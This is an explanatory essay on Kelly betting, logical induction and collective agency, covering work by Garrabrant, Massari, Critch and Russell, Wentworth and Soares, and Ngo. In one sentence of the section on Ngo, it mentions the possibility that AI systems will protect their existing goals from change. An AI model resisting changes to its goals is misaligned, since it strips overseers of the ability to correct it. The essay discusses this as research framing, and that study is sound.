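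Critics have compared the algorithm to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. The search will come as close to the solution as anyone likes, but that doesn't make it a useful method. In practice, the order in which the algorithm adds programs matters a great deal. If it lists them by length and adds one a day, a 100-bit program may not join for about 10^30 days. If it stopped adding programs after that, the proofs would fail, but the prices up to then would be the same.

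No program can work out, for every statement, how long to wait until its price is within 25 cents of its final value. If one could, it could wait that long and check whether the price was above 50 cents. The price would be above 50 cents for every theorem and below it for every statement that the axioms refute. Logicians have proved that no program can separate the two groups in this way for ordinary arithmetic.

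Defenders reply that any method of learning takes longer to find complicated patterns, and that a Bayesian also learns slowly when the right hypothesis has a small prior. They add that the construction gives a stronger guarantee than the criterion requires, because it limits how much each trader can ever earn. With the weights described above, if the kth program on the list never risks more than b dollars after it joins, its profit from then on is at most

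3 × 2^(k + b) dollars.

To see why, consider its copies with budgets above b dollars. The Budgeter never restricts them, and their combined weight is 1/2^(k + b). The firm can gain at most 1 dollar in total, and the other copies can lose at most 2, so these copies contribute at most 3 dollars to the firm.

For the tenth program and a risk of 5 dollars, the limit is 98,304 dollars. If the program makes 10 cents each time the market underprices a theorem, the market can make nearly a million such mistakes before the program reaches the limit. If the program instead puts all its money into each underpriced theorem at 90 cents and reinvests the proceeds after the proof appears, its money grows by 11 per cent each time. It then reaches the limit after about 94 mistakes. A Kelly market could make about 99 such mistakes against a trader who started with the same weight, 1/32,768 of the wealth.

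The two guarantees are therefore close when a program reinvests its winnings and the proofs arrive promptly. But a mathematical proof can take arbitrarily long, and the limit of 94 excludes the mistakes the market makes while the program waits to be paid.

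## Does a group of such traders act as one coherent agent?

Any group of log-utility traders bets exactly as one log-utility trader would if she had their total wealth and held their average belief, weighted by wealth. This remains true after every outcome, provided that she updates by Bayes' rule. Log-utility traders therefore don't need the subroutine that logical induction uses to combine the orders of many programs into those of a single firm. But the result assumes that the members all want the same thing, money, and it fails for groups whose members have different goals.

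### Two kinds of coherence

Prices or beliefs are coherent at one time if nobody can combine bets against them into a sure profit. Suppose Ann will pay up to 60 cents for a "yes" security and Ben will sell one for anything above 10 cents. Someone who deals with them separately can buy from Ben at 11 cents, sell to Ann at 59, and gain 48 cents whatever happens. Ann and Ben are therefore incoherent as a pair, even though each is coherent alone. Once they trade in one market at 35 cents, the opportunity disappears. A market with a single price for each security has this kind of coherence whatever the traders' utilities, as long as anyone can trade on a mispriced set of securities.

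Coherence over time means that today's prices agree with later ones. Suppose Ann and Ben, with equal wealth, can also trade a security that pays a dollar if the event occurs in both of the next two rounds. Ann gives this a probability of 0.36 and Ben 0.01, so its price is 0.185. The price for the first round alone is 0.35. If the event occurs, money moves to Ann and the second-round price is 37/70. Multiplying 0.35 by 37/70 gives 0.185, as the chain rule of probability requires.

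### Replacing a group with one trader

Take any group of Kelly bettors with total wealth W. Member i has wealth w_i and spends w_i × p_i(s) on outcome s, so together they spend W × P(s), where

P(s) = (sum over members of w_i × p_i(s)) / W.

A single Kelly bettor with the group's total wealth W and its wealth-weighted average belief P would spend the same amount as the group on each outcome. If outcome s occurs and its price was m(s), both her wealth and the group's become W × P(s)/m(s). Wealth shares within the group change by Bayes' rule, as they do among any Kelly bettors. If the single trader treats the members as hypotheses and their starting shares as her prior, her next belief equals the group's next average, so she matches the group in every round. This holds regardless of who else is in the market or how they bet. A member can also be a group, so groups can be nested to any depth.

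Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, illustrates this with a trader called Marge. His other two traders assign heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, as Ann and Ben do, so this section uses those names for them. Ann and Ben each have 100 dollars and can bet on a coin at even money. Marge has 200 dollars and no opinion about coins, but she thinks Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right.

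| | Ann | Ben | Ann and Ben combined | Marge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 20 dollars on heads | 80 dollars on tails | 60 dollars on tails | 60 dollars on tails |
| Wealth after heads | 120 dollars | 20 dollars | 140 dollars | 140 dollars |
| Second bet | 24 dollars on heads | 16 dollars on tails | 8 dollars on heads | 8 dollars on heads |

Marge switches to heads because she now thinks Ann is six times as likely as Ben to be right. Ann and Ben haven't changed their minds, but their combined bet also switches to heads.

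Garrabrant contrasts this with traders who bet all their money on the outcome they think more likely. Ann would then bet 100 dollars on heads and Ben 100 on tails, which cancel, while Marge would bet 200 on tails. If we add a third trader who has 100 dollars and agrees with Ann, the net bet depends on how we group them. If the three bet separately, they put a net 100 dollars on heads. If Ben groups with one of the others and the pair bets on its average belief, the net bet is 100 dollars on tails. If all three bet as one group, they put 300 dollars on tails. Kelly bettors put a net 40 dollars on tails however they are grouped.

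Garrabrant compares all-or-nothing betting to majority rule and Kelly betting to proportional representation. Kelly bettors have no reason to fight over who belongs to their group, but people do when a bloc decides by majority and then votes as one, because a new member can swing the whole bloc.

Other traders share only part of this property. The combined bets of CARA traders match those of one CARA trader who holds the logarithmic pool of their beliefs. But their bets don't depend on their wealth, so the group never gives more weight to members who have been right. For half-Kelly bettors, the change in weight depends on the price. A head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 1.8 if heads cost 50 cents and by 2.1 if it cost 35 cents, whereas at full Kelly the factor is always 6. If Ann and Ben had a gamma of 2 and planned one round ahead, no single belief would explain their combined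 bets at every price. They would bet like one such trader whose belief is 0.31 when heads costs 50 cents and 0.35 when it costs 10 cents.

This difference affects whether Ann and Ben count as a collective agent under the definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). A group meets the definition if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts them in every context the model allows, not just the one that arose. The paper sets aside trivial cases, since any behaviour fits an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. If we apply this test to betting, Ann and Ben pass when they are Kelly bettors, because Marge's belief predicts their net bet at any odds. They fail with a gamma of 2, at least if the model must give the pair one fixed belief.

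### A bargain between possible selves

Garrabrant also uses the idea of a group to argue for log utility. Before the coin lands, Ann has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. He suggests treating the first as owning 60 of her 100 dollars and the second as owning 40, in proportion to their chances of existing. Each self bets everything on the outcome in which she exists. At even money, the two bets partly cancel and leave a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

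Now suppose a winning bet earns only 95 cents for each dollar staked. The two bets would leave Ann with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. If she instead makes a single bet of 17.89 dollars on heads, she still has 117 dollars after heads, but 82.11 after tails. Betting on both sides therefore wastes money, and the two selves need a way to share what they save by stopping.

Garrabrant has them use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. If no agreement means no money, and each self's bargaining power equals her probability, they maximise

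(wealth after heads)^0.6 × (wealth after tails)^0.4.

The logarithm of this product is Ann's expected log wealth, so they agree to follow Kelly's rule, which gives the stake of 17.89 dollars at these odds.

Unlike Kelly's argument, this one doesn't depend on repeated bets. But its conclusion depends heavily on what each self is assumed to get if they don't reach an agreement. If each were guaranteed 50 dollars in that case, the same reasoning at even money would give a stake of 10 dollars instead of 20. Someone who wants to maximize expected wealth could also deny that a self who may never exist owns anything.

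### Do today's prices agree with tomorrow's?

Massari takes today's prices for all sequences of outcomes of a given length in his many-period economy and rescales them to add up to one. He proves that when equally patient traders disagree enough and total output is constant, the resulting probabilities obey the chain rule only if every trader has log utility.

The proof relies on the price of a guaranteed unit of consumption in the next period. With log utility, this price equals the discount factor after every history. With other utilities, it depends on how consumption is currently divided among traders who disagree, so it differs between histories. Rescaling all sequences of the same length by one number can't correct for that difference.

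In Massari's example, the traders have a gamma close to 0 and there are two possible outcomes, *a* and *b*. One belief puts the probability of *a* at 1/3, and the other puts it at 2/3. The rescaled price of "*a*, *a*" over two rounds is 1/3. Over three rounds, the price of "*a*, *a*, *a*" is 1/5 and the price of "*a*, *a*, *b*" is 1/10. If the first two outcomes are both *a*, one of these two sequences must occur, so their prices should add up to 1/3, but they add up to 3/10.

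Suppose a risk-neutral man who doesn't discount the future adopts these numbers as his beliefs. A trader can sell him a promise to pay a dollar after "a, a" for 1/3 of a dollar, and buy from him promises to pay a dollar after each of the longer sequences for a total of 3/10 of a dollar. If the first two outcomes are not both a, neither side owes anything. If they are, she owes a dollar after round two and is certain to receive one after round three, so she can borrow the dollar for one round. She makes 1/30 of a dollar in every case.

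She couldn't do this at the economy's actual prices. Before rescaling, and ignoring discounting, "a, a" costs 4/9, and the two longer sequences cost 8/27 and 4/27, which also add up to 4/9. The trick therefore fails against the market even without log utility. The man loses because he treats the rescaled prices as one consistent set of probabilities. Massari notes that the trick also requires trading both at the start and later.

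He also proves that these probabilities, though inconsistent over time, forecast nearly as well as Bayes' rule. On every sequence, their total log loss stays within a constant of the Bayesian average's.

### Coherent with what?

Beygelzimer and colleagues use the phrase "collective Bayesianity" for a market that updates although none of its members do. Such a group is coherent only relative to how its wealth is divided at the start. If Ann has 180 dollars and Ben 20, their average belief is 0.55, but if the amounts are reversed, it is 0.15. Both groups update correctly from then on, so they are equally coherent. If the event's true probability is 0.9, neither group's average belief will ever exceed 0.6.

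The group can also stop being coherent if money enters from outside. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal wealth and have priced the two-round security at 18.5 cents. If Ben loses the first round, he uses his salary to bring his wealth back up to Ann's, which returns the price of a second-round security to 35 cents. A trader who knew this in advance could sell the two-round security for 18.5 cents and spend 12.25 cents on 0.35 of a first-round security. If the event occurs in the first round, she receives 35 cents and buys a second-round security, which covers whatever she might owe. She keeps 6.25 cents in every case. Marge would never offer this profit, because she would still use what she learned from the first round when pricing the second.

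### When members want different things

Money is useful whatever a person's goals are, so Ann and Ben can disagree about facts and still agree on what counts as winning. A family or a company must also decide whose wishes to satisfy. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies two people with different beliefs and goals who share a robot. It looks for plans that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

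In their example, the robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

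No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities after seeing the cake can give them both 27. With more than two thirds of the weight on Alice, it gives her every cake. With more than two thirds on Bob, it gives him every cake, and in between it splits them all. Ties at the boundaries don't help. Critch and Russell prove that in a Pareto-optimal plan, each person's weight must instead be

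starting weight × the probability that person gave to the observations.

Wealth changes the same way in a market of Kelly bettors, before rescaling. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. When people share beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a group should maximise a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities.

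Each trader's weight combines their initial bargaining power with the accuracy of their predictions. If Alice has nine tenths of the weight, she may have started equal with Bob and predicted the cake's colour better, or she may have paid for most of the robot. When the group only makes forecasts, both cases lead to the same next forecast. When it chooses whose wishes to satisfy, the two cases have different justifications, because being right about a cake's colour doesn't make Alice's hunger more important than Bob's. Initial bargaining power can also outweigh accuracy. If Alice starts with 95 per cent of the weight and the cake turns out to be green, as Bob predicted, she still has 68 per cent and gets the whole cake.

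The plan also depends on both people keeping their word, since Bob has no reason to follow it after he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs before they accept the plan, and still disagree. If they learned enough from each other to hold the same beliefs, they would have nothing to bet on.

Garrabrant argues that fairness gives groups another reason to depart from a fixed utility function. In his example, a wife prefers Atlanta and her husband prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the husband will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city, so they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job. This is irrational under standard decision theory, because their choice between two cities depends on an option they no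 longer have. Garrabrant thinks it is reasonable, and that the couple won't lose money by switching back and forth if they stick to the agreement.

### Theories of composite agents

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth says that his interest began with the question of which utility function the world's financial markets maximise. He had argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that there generally isn't one, even if nobody can extract free money from the market. His simplest example is a two-person committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they will replace a plain pizza with either kind but never exchange one of those for the other. Nobody can exploit them with a cycle of trades, yet no single ranking of the pizzas describes their choices. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences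 without cycles.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), by Nate Soares, presents the argument that past trades determine who is rich, and that who is rich determines what a market will accept next, even at the same prices. Its example uses two log-utility traders, one who cares twice as much about peppers as about mushrooms and one with the reverse preference. The dialogue's numbers contain a calculus error, but corrected numbers support the point. If a mushroom costs three peppers and each trader has goods worth 180 peppers, the pepper-lover holds 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, while the mushroom-lover holds 60 peppers and 40 mushrooms. If someone then offers 16 mushrooms for 30 peppers, all or nothing, the pepper-lover would accept and the mushroom-lover would refuse, so the market's response depends on which of them owns nearly everything.

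Marge is an exception to Wentworth's claim. When log-utility traders care only about money, their wealth distribution still affects which trades they will accept, but only in the way a posterior would, so the group can be described completely as one trader with a fixed utility function and a fixed prior. Wentworth left uncertainty out of his argument and called extending it to Bayesian subagents a wide-open problem.

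Soares objects that capable traders would not stay so divided. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Each offer hurts someone, so traders in an ordinary market refuse both. If Alice and Bob accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would gain one pepper. Soares expects intelligent agents to find such deals, or to agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. He concedes that they need a shared idea of a fair division, which their utility functions alone don't provide.

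In the dialogue, Wentworth admits that this changes his view somewhat, but maintains that bacteria, human minds and existing markets often can't make such side deals. Soares agrees that many real systems pass up certain gains. They still disagree about which kind of system is the better guide to human values and advanced AI.

#### Coalitions that can't rely on honesty

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* starts from the possibility that AI systems will protect their existing goals from change. In later work he proposes a theory in which every agent, from a person to a country, consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. He rejects combining these agents through a weighted sum of their utilities, because members could gain by lying about what they want or backing out later. He prefers procedures in which members do best by acting honestly, such as letting one person cut a cake and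 the other choose. His tentative design uses a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for choosing plans and voting for values.

One critic replied that agents who merge should want a Pareto-optimal result, which again means maximising a weighted sum. Critch and Russell's theorem partly supports this reply. The best complete plan, as judged at the outset, maximises a sum with fixed weights, and the weights shift only as the plan unfolds. Ngo answers that real agents can't write a complete plan in advance or count on one another to follow it.

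The equivalence with Bayes' rule supports only the first part of his design. A prediction market can move money to accurate members because events eventually settle the bets. Ngo points out that nothing similarly settles a disagreement about values. Even for beliefs, a member large enough to move the price can gain by shading her bets, as Ann did when she owned half the money. A coalition of a few large members would often face this problem.

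#### Pools that every member prefers

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) combine agents with a logarithmic pool instead of the linear pool that Kelly bettors produce. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which expresses both its expectations and its preferences. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own.

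With two outcomes, pooling can't benefit every member. The pool lies between the members' probabilities, so if two members disagree, the one whose probability is further from 0.5 always loses. With three outcomes, every member can benefit. Suppose two agents both give the first outcome a probability of 0.9, but one gives the other two outcomes 0.08 and 0.02, while the second gives them 0.02 and 0.08. Their logarithmic pool, with equal weights, is about 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the pool makes the outcome they both favour more likely.

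A linear pool can't achieve this, however many outcomes there are. A member's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus the relative entropy from the pool to its own distribution. Entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. A mixture's entropy is never lower than the average entropy of its members, so the average gain can't be positive. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, which can go badly for everyone who isn't chosen.

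Kelly bettors can still expect to gain from joining a market, because the theorem measures benefit differently than they do. Each trader judges a bet by their own beliefs. At a price of 0.35, Ann expects betting to raise her log wealth by 0.13 nats and Ben expects his to rise by 0.17, even though there are only two outcomes. Lee and colleagues instead calculate each member's welfare as if outcomes followed the pooled distribution. That makes sense if the distribution describes what the group will bring about, but not if it is a forecast of events the group can't influence. In the three-outcome example, the pool is more confident than either member without any new evidence.

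Like Marge, the logarithmic pool doesn't depend on how we draw the groups. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing a member with several subagents leaves the pool unchanged if the subagents' distributions pool to the member's distribution and their weights add up to its weight. However, a member can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, and for some sets of agents no choice of positive weights benefits everyone.

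Lee and colleagues apply the theory to language models, treating a model's possible personas as subagents. If developers give a benevolent persona more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same, an opposing persona must also gain weight, unless similar personas lose some. They prove this about the pool, but don't claim to have found such personas inside a real model. Their analysis also covers only one moment in time, so it doesn't shift weight towards members that have predicted well, as the payouts do for Marge.
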